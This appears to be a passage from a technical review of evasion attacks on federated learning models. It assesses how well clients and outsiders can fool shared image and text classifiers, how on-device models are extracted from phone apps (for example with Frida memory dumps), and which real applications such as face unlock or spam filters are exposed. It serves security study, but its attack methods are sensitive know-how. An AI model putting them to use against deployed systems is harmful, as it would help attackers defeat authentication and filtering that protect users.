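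Li and colleagues attribute the robustness of federated models to the spread of training data over many clients and the averaging of the clients' updates. In their experiments, increasing either one made attacks less successful. But the attacker in those experiments used a surrogate model, so the results concern how well an attack transfers from one model to another, which a client with the shared model's weights does not need.

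The measured accuracy may also overstate the model's robustness, because PGD can miss a change that would work. Li and colleagues used ten steps and no random restarts. A longer run, or a second run from another starting point, might have fooled the model on images where the first run failed. PGD can also stall where the loss is almost flat around an image, so a model can look robust only because its gradients are useless to the attack.

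It is hard to say how much difference this would make. Restarts made little difference in Mądry and colleagues' experiments, but those runs were long enough to level off, and a ten-step run may not be. In Li and colleagues' experiments with surrogates, AutoAttack, a stronger combination of several attacks, had higher transfer rates than PGD. Running AutoAttack directly against both ImageNet200 models would show whether the federated model's lead is real.

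Even if it is, the extra robustness doesn't protect users much. At matched accuracy, the attack still made about three-quarters of the federated ImageNet200 model's correct answers wrong, with changes a quarter as large as those allowed on CIFAR-10. An attacker who can choose which image to send does better still, because they can test each one on their own copy of the model. If the attack fails on 24% of usable images and failures are independent, the chance that three candidates all fail is about 1.4%, and the attacker can find out which one works before anyone else sees it. The extra robustness gives some protection against an attacker who needs one particular image misclassified, because that attacker can't switch to another.

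### Undefended models in recent work

Work from 2025 and 2026 gives no reason to think that undefended federated models have become safer. A 2025 survey by Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues still relies on Kim and colleagues for its account of internal evasion attacks. *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes adversarial training, in which the model also learns from attacked inputs, as the only effective defence against evasion so far. It adds that this training is resource-intensive and works only against the kinds of attack it included.

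*From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence*, also from 2026, observes that only a few researchers have proposed ways to strengthen evasion attacks in federated learning. One likely reason is that existing attacks leave little to improve against an undefended classifier shared by all clients. PGD, from 2017, already reduces such a classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about zero. Attacks are harder when the victim's model differs from the attacker's.

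The measurements above come from convolutional image networks and one small classifier on top of BERT. None come from a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, that clients trained end to end. But PGD isn't specific to convolutional networks, and a client that can train a transformer can also run PGD on it. The attack needs no changes for images, but for text the attacker must still turn a useful direction into actual words, which was also the difficulty in the Fake News experiment.

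Federated fine-tuning, in which clients jointly adapt a model that someone else has already trained, could change how much an insider gains. If the original model is public, an outsider also has most of the weights, and a client's only advantage is knowing the part that the federation trained. The Fake News experiment is a small example, because BERT is public and the clients trained only the classifier. The model still classified 25% of articles correctly under attack by an outsider who lacked only the right classifier weights, and none under attack by a client. Both attackers altered embeddings directly, so the gap could be wider or narrower for attackers who have to write text.

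## How much of the attack survives when the victim's model differs?

Personalised federated learning gives clients different models. Even under FedAvg, a client may later train its copy further on its own data, which is called local tuning. An attacker may also have only an old copy of the model, or have no readable copy and need to train a surrogate. In all these cases, the attacker computes an adversarial example on one model and hopes it works on another.

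### Measuring how alike two models are

Kim and colleagues use two measures of similarity. The first is the inter-boundary distance, which they take from earlier work by Tramèr and colleagues. Start from an input $x$ that both models classify correctly, and change it steadily in one direction $d$ until a model $h$ gives a different answer. The distance travelled is

$$N_d(h, x) = \min\{\epsilon > 0 : h(x + \epsilon d) \neq h(x)\}$$

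and the inter-boundary distance is the gap between the two models' results:

$$I_d(h, h', x) = |N_d(h, x) - N_d(h', x)|$$

The direction $d$ has length 1, so these are $\ell_2$ distances, like the budget in the experiments. The "legitimate" direction points to the nearest data point with another label, and the "adversarial" direction points to an adversarial example. Suppose the attacker's model changes its answer after a distance of 2 in the adversarial direction and the victim's after 3. The inter-boundary distance is then 1, and a budget of 4.5 is enough to fool both models. If the victim's model changes its answer only after 10, that budget is too small and the attack fails in that direction.

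Gradient alignment compares the directions in which the two models' losses rise fastest as the input changes. Li and colleagues show why this matters. If the loss is roughly linear over the budget, an attacker who follows the surrogate's gradient achieves this fraction of what a white-box attacker could:

$$R = \frac{\nabla_x \ell' \cdot \nabla_x \ell}{\|\nabla_x \ell'\|_2 \, \|\nabla_x \ell\|_2}$$

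Here $\ell'$ is the surrogate's loss and $\ell$ is the victim's. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In the earlier linear example, an attacker with three in four signs right had a cosine of 0.5 and got half the full effect. Kim and colleagues use a reversed scale, where 0 means perfect alignment and higher values mean weaker alignment.

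They measured both quantities between clients on CIFAR-10 for three training methods. FedEM is a form of personalised federated learning, and "local" means each client trained alone.

| Training method | Inter-boundary distance, legitimate | Inter-boundary distance, adversarial | Gradient alignment (0 = identical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| FedEM | 6.82 | 4.48 | 0.78 |
| Local | 24.2 | 24.0 | 1.31 |

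The adversarial distance of 24.0 between local models is more than five times the attacker's budget of 4.5. If the gap between the models is larger than the budget, an attacker that can reach its own model's boundary within the budget cannot reach the victim's boundary in that direction. For FedEM, the average gap is about as large as the budget. It also varies a lot between clients, so some victims should be much easier to fool than others.

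### Personalised and locally trained models

FedEM assumes that each client's data is a mixture of a few underlying distributions, three in these experiments. The clients jointly train one component model $h_m$ for each distribution. Each client $c$ also estimates its own mixing weights $\pi_{c,m}$, which add up to 1, and uses the combination

$$h_c = \sum_m \pi_{c,m} h_m$$

Kim and colleagues ran the same attack as on FedAvg, with one client attacking another. They again compared it with an attack by an outsider who had trained a separate FedAvg model. The last column below gives the share of the original accuracy that the client attack removed.

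| Dataset | Method | No attack | Attack by a client | Attack by an outsider | Share of accuracy lost to a client |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FedEM | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 83% |
| CIFAR-10 | Local | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 13% |
| CelebA | FedEM | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 84% |
| CelebA | Local | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 39% |
| Fake News | FedEM | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 66% |
| Fake News | Local | 0.79 | 0.23 | 0.48 | 71% |
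| CIFAR-100 | FedEM | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 91% |
| CIFAR-100 | Local | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 86% |

Adversarial accuracy means little without clean accuracy for comparison. On CIFAR-10, the local models' adversarial accuracy of 0.33 is only 5 points below their clean accuracy, so the attack barely affected them. But their clean accuracy was already low, because each had on average only a fortieth of the data. FedEM's adversarial accuracy of 0.13 is 63 points below its clean accuracy. Personalisation therefore preserved about a sixth of the correct answers, while FedAvg lost them all.

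A client choosing between these models also has to consider how often it will face an attack. If a share $q$ of its CIFAR-10 inputs are adversarial, a FedEM model correctly classifies a fraction $0.76 - 0.63q$ of all inputs and a local model $0.38 - 0.05q$. The local model is more accurate only when more than about two-thirds of all inputs are adversarial. This comparison counts every mistake equally, which would be wrong for a face lock, where one successful attack may matter more than a hundred failed logins by the owner.

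Clients that trained their own models without federation were not reliably protected either. These local models lost 71% of their accuracy on Fake News and 86% on CIFAR-100, even though the attacker had only black-box access. Against local models on CelebA and CIFAR-100, the outsider did slightly better than a client. This is not surprising, because the outsider built its surrogate from a whole simulated federation, while the client's surrogate used only one client's data.

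However, the comparison with clean accuracy is flawed because Kim and colleagues measured clean accuracy on the victim's data but took the inputs for the attack from the attacker's data. When clients hold different kinds of data, a personalised or local model may do worse on another client's images even if nobody has altered them. This difference in data may account for part of the loss in the last column, and on CIFAR-10 it could explain the local models' whole 5-point drop. Testing each victim's model on the attacker's unaltered images would show how much of the loss the attack causes.

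### Can an attacker do better against FedEM?

The score of 0.13 may also make FedEM look safer than it is. The server averages each of the three component models across clients and sends them back, so a malicious client has every part of the victim's model except its mixing weights. That leaves two unknown numbers, since the third weight follows from the other two. The attacker in the main experiment attacked its own mixture, but a better attacker could search for a change to the input that fools many mixtures at once.

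An experiment with colluding clients suggests that this would work. Kim and colleagues chose three malicious clients, each with data from one of the three distributions. The clients computed changes to the same image on their own models and averaged them. The attack succeeded against FedEM more often as more clients contributed. But a single client could probably do much the same, because it already has all three components. Taking more PGD steps also made the attack more effective against FedEM, but made little difference against local models.

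FedEM's protection depends on clients having different data. When Kim and colleagues made the clients' data more alike, FedEM became less accurate and easier to attack. Clients with similar data learn similar mixing weights and so end up with similar models.

Clients that spent more rounds tuning a FedAvg model on their own data also withstood attacks from other clients better, because their models became less alike. Clean accuracy eventually fell as the models overfitted to small local datasets. Tuning changed FedEM's clean accuracy less and made it somewhat more robust.

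An attacker can partly undo the protection that tuning gives a victim by keeping an untuned copy of the shared model. Tuning moves each client's model away from the shared one in a different direction, so the untuned copy is likely to be closer to the victim's model than the attacker's own tuned copy is.

### Attacks by a client that never reads the model

Li and colleagues propose an attack in which malicious clients train honestly and later attack through a surrogate model instead of reading the shared one. The attacker trains the surrogate centrally on the pooled data of all the clients it controls. The main experiment used the same set-up as their white-box tests on CIFAR-10, with a ResNet50 as the victim's model and 100 clients with 500 images each.

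They measured success by the transfer rate, which is the share of altered inputs fooling the surrogate that also fool the victim's model. It includes only inputs that both models classify correctly before alteration. This avoids the problem with clean accuracy in Kim and colleagues' comparison, because it excludes images that the victim's model would have got wrong anyway.

| Malicious clients out of 100 | Surrogate with ordinary training | Surrogate with pretraining and augmentation |
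|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.49% | about 36% |
| 2 | about 3% | about 48% |
| 10 | 57.69% | over 80% |
| 20 | about 90% | – |
| 30 | 83.91% | – |
| 100 | 68.94% | – |

One client's 500 images were almost useless on their own. The surrogates in the last column were trained first on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs, and then on automatically varied copies of the clients' images. This made the attack far more effective with one or two clients, but anyone can use public photographs and this standard form of augmentation, so that part of the improvement doesn't come from belonging to the federation.

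The paper's abstract gives a transfer rate of over 80% with 3% of the clients' data. The experiments reached this rate with AutoAttack instead of PGD. With PGD, even the pretrained and augmented surrogate needed data from 7 to 10 clients to pass 80%.

The amount of data the attacker holds seems to matter more than the number of clients it controls. With a tenth of the training data, about 5,000 images, the attacker achieved a transfer rate of over 60% when it controlled one client out of ten and over 70% when it controlled three out of 30. Ten clients out of 100 hold the same amount of data. With a fifth of the data, the rate was about 90% whether the attacker controlled two clients out of ten or 20 out of 100.

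This makes the attack much more plausible in a cross-silo federation than in a cross-device one. If ten hospitals have similar amounts of data, each holds a tenth of the total by itself. In a federation of a million phones, an attacker would need 100,000 phones to match that share, although a smaller share of a much larger dataset might be enough.

The results also depend on the network and on how closely the datasets match. With the smaller CNN, 20 of 100 clients gave a transfer rate of about 50%. A surrogate trained on CIFAR-100 was ineffective against a model trained on CIFAR-10, though both datasets consist of small photographs.

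### Why did more data eventually make the attack worse?

With ordinary training, the transfer rate peaked at around 20 clients and then fell. Li and colleagues suggest that extra data helps while the surrogate is less accurate than the victim's model. Once the two are about equally accurate, the main remaining difference is that the surrogate was trained centrally and the victim's model was trained federatedly.

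They tested this by training the surrogate in a small federation that the attacker simulated on its own machines. The rate then kept rising as the number of clients grew, and reached 99% when the attacker held the data of all 100 clients, which no realistic attacker would. With only a few clients, federated training helped only slightly.

The attacker does not need to know how the real federation divided its data. Over four repetitions, Li and colleagues found no significant difference between surrogates that used the same division as the victim's model and surrogates that used another. However, the attacker may need to know the training settings. Learning rate and momentum differ here too, which also complicated the white-box comparison, so the better match may come partly from these settings rather than from federation itself.

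The same explanation casts doubt on their claim that federated models resist transferred attacks better than centralised ones. A centralised surrogate trained on all the data fooled a federated ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 at a rate of 71.94%, compared with 91.48% for another centralised model. But when the surrogate was federated too, the rate against the federated model was 99.83%. The order was the same in the other two tests:

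| Model and dataset | Centralised surrogate, centralised victim | Centralised surrogate, federated victim | Federated surrogate, federated victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | 91.48% | 71.94% | 99.83% |
| CNN, CIFAR-10 | 68.19% | 56.59% | 76.32% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet200 | 83.13% | 54.00% | 95.60% |

In these tests, federated models were harder to fool only when the attacker's surrogate was trained differently from the victim's model. Every client knows that the victim's model is federated, so an attacking client can avoid this mismatch. Zhang, Li and colleagues also regard federated models as no less fragile than centrally trained ones in *Delving into the Adversarial Robustness of Federated Learning*.

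### Is a surrogate better than querying the model?

Li and colleagues also compared their attack with one that trains the surrogate on labels obtained by querying the victim. This query-based attack needs 500 queries to label as many images as one client holds, and 5,000 to match ten clients. It did slightly better than their ordinary surrogate, but worse than the surrogate with federated training at every number of clients they tried.

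Li and colleagues argue that querying is difficult because many services charge for access or look for suspicious patterns of queries. This is a good argument when the model runs on a server, but if an app runs it on the attacker's phone, the attacker may be able to query it as often as they like without the company noticing, even if the app hides the weights. Such an attacker could combine both methods, which Li and colleagues expect to work better than either alone. They did not compare their attack with the other kind of query attack, which refines a single input using the victim's answers and needs no surrogate.

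### How well does an old copy work?

Li and colleagues also tested how useful a stale copy of the model is. They trained a model until it reached 90% accuracy, after about 75 epochs, and used copies saved during training to attack the finished version. The transfer rates were 89.98% for the copy from epoch 20, 91.45% for epoch 40 and 94.66% for epoch 60.

A copy from about a quarter of the way through training worked better than a surrogate trained on 30 clients' data (83.91%). If this holds for other models, having only a stale copy hinders an attacker only slightly, at least while the finished model keeps the same architecture and task. A copy from the first few rounds could be much less useful, because the model has learned little by then.

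The "white-box" rate of 91.48% in Li and colleagues' results looks wrong, because it is lower than the rate for the 60-epoch copy. Their federated ResNet50 withstood PGD on only 0.05% of images, so a true white-box attack should have come close to 100%. The figure is identical to the transfer rate between two centralised models, so it may be a copying error. If so, the rates for the saved copies could still be correct.

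### Do uneven data and more averaging help the defender?

In further experiments, Li and colleagues varied the federation and kept the attack the same. They report Spearman correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and measure how consistently one quantity rises or falls with another.

- *Averaging:* The more clients the server averaged in each round, the lower the transfer rate. The correlations were −0.79 for ResNet50 and −0.83 for the CNN with a surrogate trained on all the data, and −0.71 and −0.77 with one trained on 30 clients' data. The trend was similar for three other ways of combining updates.
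- *Number of clients:* Dividing the same data among more clients also lowered the transfer rate, with correlations of −0.63 for ResNet50 and −0.83 for the CNN.
- *Classes per client:* The transfer rate rose when each client held more of the ten classes, so that clients' data became more alike. The correlations were 0.76 and 0.80 for ResNet50, and 0.67 and 0.45 for the CNN.
- *Other kinds of unevenness:* Li and colleagues also varied the mix of classes with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating uneven splits, and varied how many examples each client had. Both had an effect with ResNet50, but neither had a detectable effect with the CNN.

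A Spearman correlation measures how consistent a trend is but not how large, so even a very consistent trend can be too small to stop an attacker. All the surrogates in these experiments were also trained centrally, so more averaging and more unevenness may simply have made the victim's model less like a centralised one. The attacker could respond by using federated learning to train its surrogate. Li and colleagues' advice to average more clients per round is therefore mainly useful against an attacker who can't read the model and trains its surrogate centrally.

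The theoretical support for these findings is weak. One theorem shows that averaging the outputs of $n$ independently trained models reduces part of the expected error on adversarial inputs by a factor of $n$. FedAvg averages weights instead of outputs, and its clients start each round from the same model, so their models are not independent.

Another theorem gives a lower bound on $R$, the cosine between the gradients, for a simple class of models. The bound is lower when clients' data differ more, and Li and colleagues conclude that attacks then transfer less. This does not follow, because the actual value of $R$ may stay well above the bound. The bound is also higher when more clients take part in each round, so the same reasoning would predict that averaging more clients helps the attacker, but they found the opposite in their experiments.

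### A bound based on clients' labels

*Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks* attempts a more direct, four-step proof for FedProx. It measures transfer by the difference between the attacker's and victim's losses on the same adversarial example $x'$, where a smaller difference means better transfer.

1. It starts from the bound in the previous section: the difference in loss is at most $\iota \, \|w_A - w_V\|$, a constant times the distance between the two models' weights. This assumes that the loss is Lipschitz continuous in the weights, meaning that such a constant exists.

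2. It follows the distance $\Delta_s$ between the two models after $s$ local training steps. Each step can stretch the existing distance by a factor $b$ and add a new difference because the clients have different proportions of each label:

$$\Delta_s \le b\,\Delta_{s-1} + \eta\, G_{s-1} D, \qquad b = 1 - \eta\mu + \eta\gamma$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\mu$ is the strength of FedProx's penalty for moving away from the shared model, and $\gamma$ limits how fast the gradient changes with the weights. $G_{s-1}$ is the largest gradient at the attacker's previous step, and $D$ is the difference between the clients' label distributions.

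3. Both clients start the round from the same shared model, so $\Delta_0 = 0$. Applying the inequality $m$ times gives

$$\Delta_m \le \eta D \sum_{l=0}^{m-1} b^l G_{m-1-l}$$

4. Multiplying by $\iota$ turns this into a bound on the difference in loss.

The argument needs two corrections. The theorem adds $D$ to the sum over steps, while the proof multiplies them, as above. The paper also defines $D$ as the size of $\sum_c \big(p_V(c) - p_A(c)\big)$, where $p_V(c)$ and $p_A(c)$ are the shares of class $c$ in the victim's and attacker's data. Each set of shares adds up to 1, so this is always zero, and the bound would imply that all clients end each round with identical models. The formula makes sense if $D$ is the sum of the absolute differences, which the paper measures in its experiments. If one client has 90% cats and 10% dogs and the other has the reverse, the printed version gives 0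 and the corrected one gives 1.6.

Even then, the proof assumes that clients' images of a given class all come from the same distribution. Two hospitals with the same proportion of cancer cases would have $D = 0$, and the proof would treat their models as identical, even if their scanners produced very different images. Two clients with images from the same source would also learn somewhat different weights because they hold different examples.

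### What does the bound prove?

An upper bound on the difference in loss between the attacker's and victim's models can show that an attack will succeed. With ten classes, a model whose cross-entropy loss exceeds $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ gives the correct label a probability below 10%, so some other class has a higher probability and the model's answer is wrong. If the attacker reaches a loss of 12 on its own model and the bound is 5, the victim's loss is at least 7 and the attack must succeed.

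The bound cannot show that an attack will fail. If the clients' labels differ greatly, the bound allows their losses to differ greatly but does not require it. The victim's loss could also be higher than the attacker's, in which case an attack that worked even better on the victim would count as poor transfer under the paper's measure.

The bound may also be too loose to guarantee success in practice. The factor $b$ exceeds 1 whenever $\gamma$ is larger than $\mu$, and the bound then grows exponentially with the number of local steps. For example, with the paper's learning rate of 0.01 and the invented values $\gamma = 10$ and $\mu = 0.1$, $b$ is 1.099. After 100 steps, the powers of $b$ add up to about 127,000, compared with 100 if $b$ were exactly 1. A bound that large would not usefully constrain a loss of 12.

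The predicted trends appeared in the paper's experiments. Attack success fell sharply as the distance between the models' weights grew. The difference in loss grew with the difference in label distributions, with Spearman correlations above 0.4 on one dataset and above 0.5 on the other. These correlations are moderate, so differences in label distributions predict transfer only roughly.

### Transfer attacks on FedProx

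The second half of *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks* reports how often such attacks succeed. The experiments used two image networks, VGG11 and WRN28, on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. Each run had 10 or 100 clients, with either 80% or all of them taking part in each round. The clients had similar data in some runs and uneven mixes of classes in others. The attacker used its own local model with a budget of 8/255 and took 100 steps, ten times as many as in the main experiments of Kim and colleagues or Li and colleagues. The experiments covered four attacks related to PGD.

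The undefended models classified fewer than 1% of the attacked images correctly in every case.

| Dataset | Clients' data | Clean accuracy, VGG11 | Clean accuracy, WRN28 | Accuracy under each of the four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Alike | 94.49% | 88.67% | below 1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Uneven | 87.01% | 75.56% | below 1% |
| SVHN | Alike | 97.78% | 96.50% | below 1% |
| SVHN | Uneven | 95.34% | 92.45% | below 1% |

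According to the paper, the attacks tended to be slightly less effective when data were uneven, as its theorem would suggest. Any such difference can't be seen here because the results are below 1% either way. Uneven data made the models less accurate without giving them any useful protection.

This result is much worse for the defender than FedEM's 0.13 on CIFAR-10, and the training methods may explain why. FedEM is designed to give clients different models. FedProx restarts every client from the shared model in each round and penalises it for moving away, and clients in these experiments went through their data only one to three times per round. Their models probably stayed similar even when their data differed. The longer attacks may also have contributed, since Kim and colleagues found that extra steps made attacks on FedEM more successful too.

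## What must be true before an adversarial example harms anyone?

In the laboratory, researchers give the attacker a model and feed the altered input directly into the victim's copy. A real attacker must be able to read the model that victims run, or one close to it. It must then get an altered input to the victim's copy, and the alteration must still work when it arrives. The attacker must also have a reason to prefer this attack to easier ways of reaching the same goal. Which of these conditions fail depends on the application.

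### Can a client read the model that victims run?

Li and colleagues doubt that a client could get the shared model out of an app such as Gboard. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) tested how hard this is with ordinary phone apps. Of 46,753 Android apps collected from Google Play and two Chinese app stores, 1,468 ran machine-learning models on the phone. Of these, 602 (41%) stored their models without encryption, so anyone could copy them from the installation package. On Google Play the share was 74% (131 of 178 apps).

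Encryption did not protect the other models well. An app must decrypt its model to run it, which leaves readable weights in the phone's memory. Sun and colleagues installed apps on their own phones and used Frida, an off-the-shelf tool that inserts code into running apps, to copy large blocks of memory just before the apps released them. They used other methods when this failed. Of the 82 apps they tried, they got the machine-learning feature to start in 29 and extracted models from 18 of those. They give the success rate as 66%, but 18 out of 29 is 62%. They also recovered the models from a loan app that had encrypted them twice.

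The researchers couldn't start the feature in 53 apps, but those apps weren't necessarily more secure. Many of the Chinese apps required a local phone number or bank account, which a real customer would have. The researchers also favoured widely used models, so their sample wasn't random. But they deliberately kept their tool simple and regard their results as a conservative estimate of the problem.

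Later work had similar success. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of attacks and defences, reports that one study extracted 16,500 models from more than 200,000 Android apps. The review also describes DeMistify, an automated tool that extracted and reused models from 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps. Apple makes the files of iPhone apps harder to inspect, but *A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps* (2023) reports successful attacks on real iPhone apps.

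These studies examined finished models that make predictions, not the copies that phones receive for federated training. But training also needs the weights in memory, usually for longer than a single prediction does. An attacker would have to break into the app, as Li and colleagues say, but a competent person can often do that on their own phone. Google may well protect Gboard better than the average developer protects a camera filter. Google was among the 12 vendors that Sun and colleagues contacted about leaked models, but they kept the apps anonymous, so we can't tell whether Gboard was one of them.

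#### Stronger locks

*Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (2025) lists several ways to protect a model besides encrypting it. An app can require an authorisation token from a remote server, store the model as native code instead of a plain file, or mask the weights until it needs them. These measures make extraction more laborious, but the phone still computes with the real weights. Tools such as *NeuroDeX* (2025) also turn compiled models back into a readable form.

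A trusted execution environment is a more serious obstacle. It uses the phone's hardware to keep a region of memory closed to ordinary software. Developers can run a whole model inside such an environment or only selected layers, according to *SoK*, a review of the security of AI models on phones (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). If they protect only some layers, an attacker may be able to read the others. Huang and colleagues say that current defences are partial, reduce performance and make deployment harder. They leave training on the phone to future research. Training is probably harder to enclose than prediction, because it needs more memory to hold each layer's intermediate results until it has computed the gradients.

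Attestation can exclude phones with a modified app or operating system. The device's hardware signs a statement about the software it is running, and the server sends the model only if it accepts the statement. Attestation fails if the attacker can read the app's memory without changing anything the statement covers.

Hardware protection seems to be rare in federated-learning software. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists the protections offered by 14 platforms, and only Huawei's includes trusted execution environments. Seven offer secure aggregation, which hides each client's update from the server but leaves the shared model readable to clients. The list does not show which protections users switch on. Six of the platforms, including Google's, are only simulators, so the list also does not show how Google protects Gboard.

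#### Models that change before release

A client that can read its copy of the shared model may still not have the exact model that victims run. Huang and colleagues note that developers often compress models for phones, for example by storing each weight with fewer bits (quantisation) or removing some weights (pruning). A company may also train the model further after federated training ends.

If the deployed model differs from the shared one, the client's copy is only a surrogate, though probably a good one. Li and colleagues found that even old copies worked well, but they did not test compressed models. An input that only just fools the original could fail on a compressed version, so a careful attacker would push it well past the decision boundary. The attack would be harder if the company switched to a different architecture or used the federated model to train a new one.

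#### What federation adds on phones

If outsiders can open the released app as easily as clients can, being a client gives an attacker little extra. *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same danger without federated learning. An app store sends every user an identical model, so an attacker who extracts it from one phone has white-box knowledge of the model on every other phone. Public models make the outsider's job easier still. In *Smart App Attack*, Huang and Chen (2022) attacked models in Android apps by building close imitations from pretrained models on TensorFlow Hub, a public library.

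Sun and colleagues' survey suggests that many of the models most worth attacking are already on phones. It found on-device models for face recognition and for liveness detection, which checks that a live person, not a photograph, is in front of the camera. It also found 1,341 apps that used models on remote servers, mostly for speech and language, and none of these uses was critical to security.

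Federation could matter more if a company protected the released model with secure hardware but sent training copies to ordinary memory, because the training copies would then be the easier target. Federation also matters when the finished model never leaves the members' own servers, as in the earlier example of banks that share a fraud detector.

### Can the attacker get an input to the victim's model?

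Huang and colleagues point out that the user of a phone normally controls what its models receive, because the user takes the photograph or types the text. An attacker who fools their own copy of a model harms nobody if no other copy receives the altered input.

The exception is a device that checks its own user on somebody else's behalf. The loan app with the doubly encrypted models, for example, used them to read identity cards and to check that the applicant was a live person. The attacker would be the applicant and the victim would be the lender. But an applicant with full control of the phone may not need an adversarial example, because they could try replacing the model or altering the app to report a pass whatever the camera sees. An adversarial image would be more useful if the lender repeated the check on its own server or could detect tampering with the app.

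The attacker can reach other people's models only through a channel that the victims leave open. Anyone can send an email, and a camera in a public place records whoever walks past. Microphones are also open, but using one can be harder than it looks. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, consider an attacker who hides a command to a voice assistant in a voicemail or television advertisement. The disguise is useful only if someone is there to hear the command, and that person would notice if the assistant confirmed it aloud.

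In FedAvg, clients exchange models with the server and do not send one another inputs to classify, so taking part does not give an attacker a channel for delivering adversarial examples to other clients. Members of a cross-silo federation may still have such a channel through their normal business. For example, hospitals send each other scans when they refer patients, and banks send each other payments.

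### Does the change survive?

An input often changes on its way from the attacker to the model. A camera adds noise, a website may compress an upload, and an app resizes the image. Slides for a 2024 talk by Hammel show how easily such changes can undo a subtle alteration. In his example, a classifier mistook an altered stop sign for a speed limit of 50 when it received the image file, but recognised a stop sign in a smartphone photograph of the same image. The alteration also failed when the sign was in a different position. Hammel suggests larger stickers for an attack that has to survive a camera. The example doesn't measure how often such attacks fail.

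A client can prepare for any processing it knows about. If the app includes the preprocessing steps, the attacker can run each candidate through them before testing it on the model. Lighting and camera angle are harder to predict, so the attacker has to look for an alteration that works under many simulated conditions, and that alteration will probably have to be larger.

Software imposes stricter rules. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022), a study of Windows malware, explains that an attacker can use gradients to alter the features a detector extracts from a program, but only if they can then build a program that has those features. The new program must also still do what its author wants. In network traffic, one feature often limits another. For instance, the number of packets times their average size must equal the total number of bytes, so an attacker can't choose all three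 freely.

These restrictions make real attacks harder than laboratory ones, but real attackers also have freedoms that laboratory attackers lack. Gilmer and colleagues classify attacks by what the attacker may submit:

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| An original with a change that nobody could notice | They found no compelling example |
| An original with any change that preserves its content | A pirated boxing match, which viewers will watch even if the picture is cropped |
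| Anything that does not look suspicious | A disguise that gets a banned person past cameras and guards |
| Anything with the required content or function | Spam that still advertises a product, or malware that still runs |
| Anything at all | A face shown to a stolen phone |

They found that well over fifty papers on defences gave the attacker a random starting image and a small norm budget. This setting is closest to the first row of the table. Few real attackers have to work within such limits. A spammer, for example, can write a new message from scratch, however different it is from an old one. Laboratory success rates can therefore understate what an attacker with a free choice of input can do. They can also overstate it, because the laboratory attacker sets every pixel exactly and nothing alters the image afterwards.

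### Is there an easier way?

Researchers often motivate work on adversarial examples with a subtly altered stop sign that a self-driving car misreads. Gilmer and colleagues reply that knocking the sign over or putting a bag over it would be easier. Either attack takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and on any car's software. Gilmer and colleagues make a similar point about number plates that a traffic camera misreads. A person may review the photograph and read the plate correctly, so a driver would do better to hide the plate from the camera.

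In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue that attackers use simple tactics against systems that rely on machine learning, and that researchers should consider the resources an attack requires. In slides for a 2023 conference talk, Apruzzese and colleagues report that of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from leading security conferences, only three gave a cost in money and none counted human effort.

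They also looked at a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of the field. Query counts therefore gave a misleading picture of which attack took less effort, because they left out the teams' time.

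A client's copy of the model can also make simple tactics easier. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered inputs until the model makes a mistake. Against a model on a server, the attacker has to send many suspicious inputs and risks detection, but a client can test them privately on its own copy. If a filter misses 2% of ordinary spam (an invented figure), a spammer with a copy needs about 50 drafts on average to find one that passes, and has to send only that one. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that attackers who do not compute gradients could make random changes to a file and keep those that work best, which is much the same strategy as a gradient attack.

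Even if real attackers don't compute gradients, they may still find the model useful because they can test ideas on it in private. They don't need expertise in machine learning to do this.

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper by Gilmer and colleagues, disagrees with his co-authors' view that a classifier should be easier to attack if it makes mistakes on more of the possible inputs. He thinks the number of mistakes usually matters less for security than whether an attacker can find them easily and repeat them, and whether different models share them. His fast gradient sign method predictably finds such mistakes even though they make up a vanishingly small part of the possible inputs. By Goodfellow's standard, FedAvg suits the attacker, because all clients' models make the same mistakes and any client can look for them in private.

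### Five applications

#### Next-word prediction

The main obstacle to attacking a predictive keyboard with an adversarial example is getting the owner to type it. Even if the owner did, the result would be a bad suggestion that they can ignore. To make the keyboard recommend a certain brand, an attacker has to change the model itself, which Enthoven and Al-Ars give as an example of poisoning.

Gboard is a poor test of whether evasion attacks are practical, because they would do little harm there even if clients could read the model.

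#### Face unlock

Enthoven and Al-Ars give on-device face recognition as an example of a use where the attack could work well. Gilmer and colleagues note that an attacker with a stolen phone can show the camera anything, and they cite a reported attack that fooled the face recognition on Apple's iPhone X. The iPhone X uses depth as well as an ordinary image, so a printed photograph with altered pixels is unlikely to fool it.

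The shared model is also only part of such a lock. The phone compares the face it sees with data stored when the owner set up the lock, and other clients don't have these data. An attacker would need photographs of the owner and a way to turn the computed face into a physical object. It may be easier to watch the owner type the passcode and then steal the phone.

Access to the model would be most useful for testing attacks in advance. If a lock allows only a few attempts before it requires a passcode, an attacker with a copy of the model could try many masks on the copy and use the real attempts for the best ones.

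#### Spam filtering

Spam filters are a much better fit. Anyone can send a message, and text normally arrives as the sender wrote it. The message has to keep its advertisement or link, but the spammer can change everything else. Spammers also have a financial motive and have been trying to evade filters for decades.

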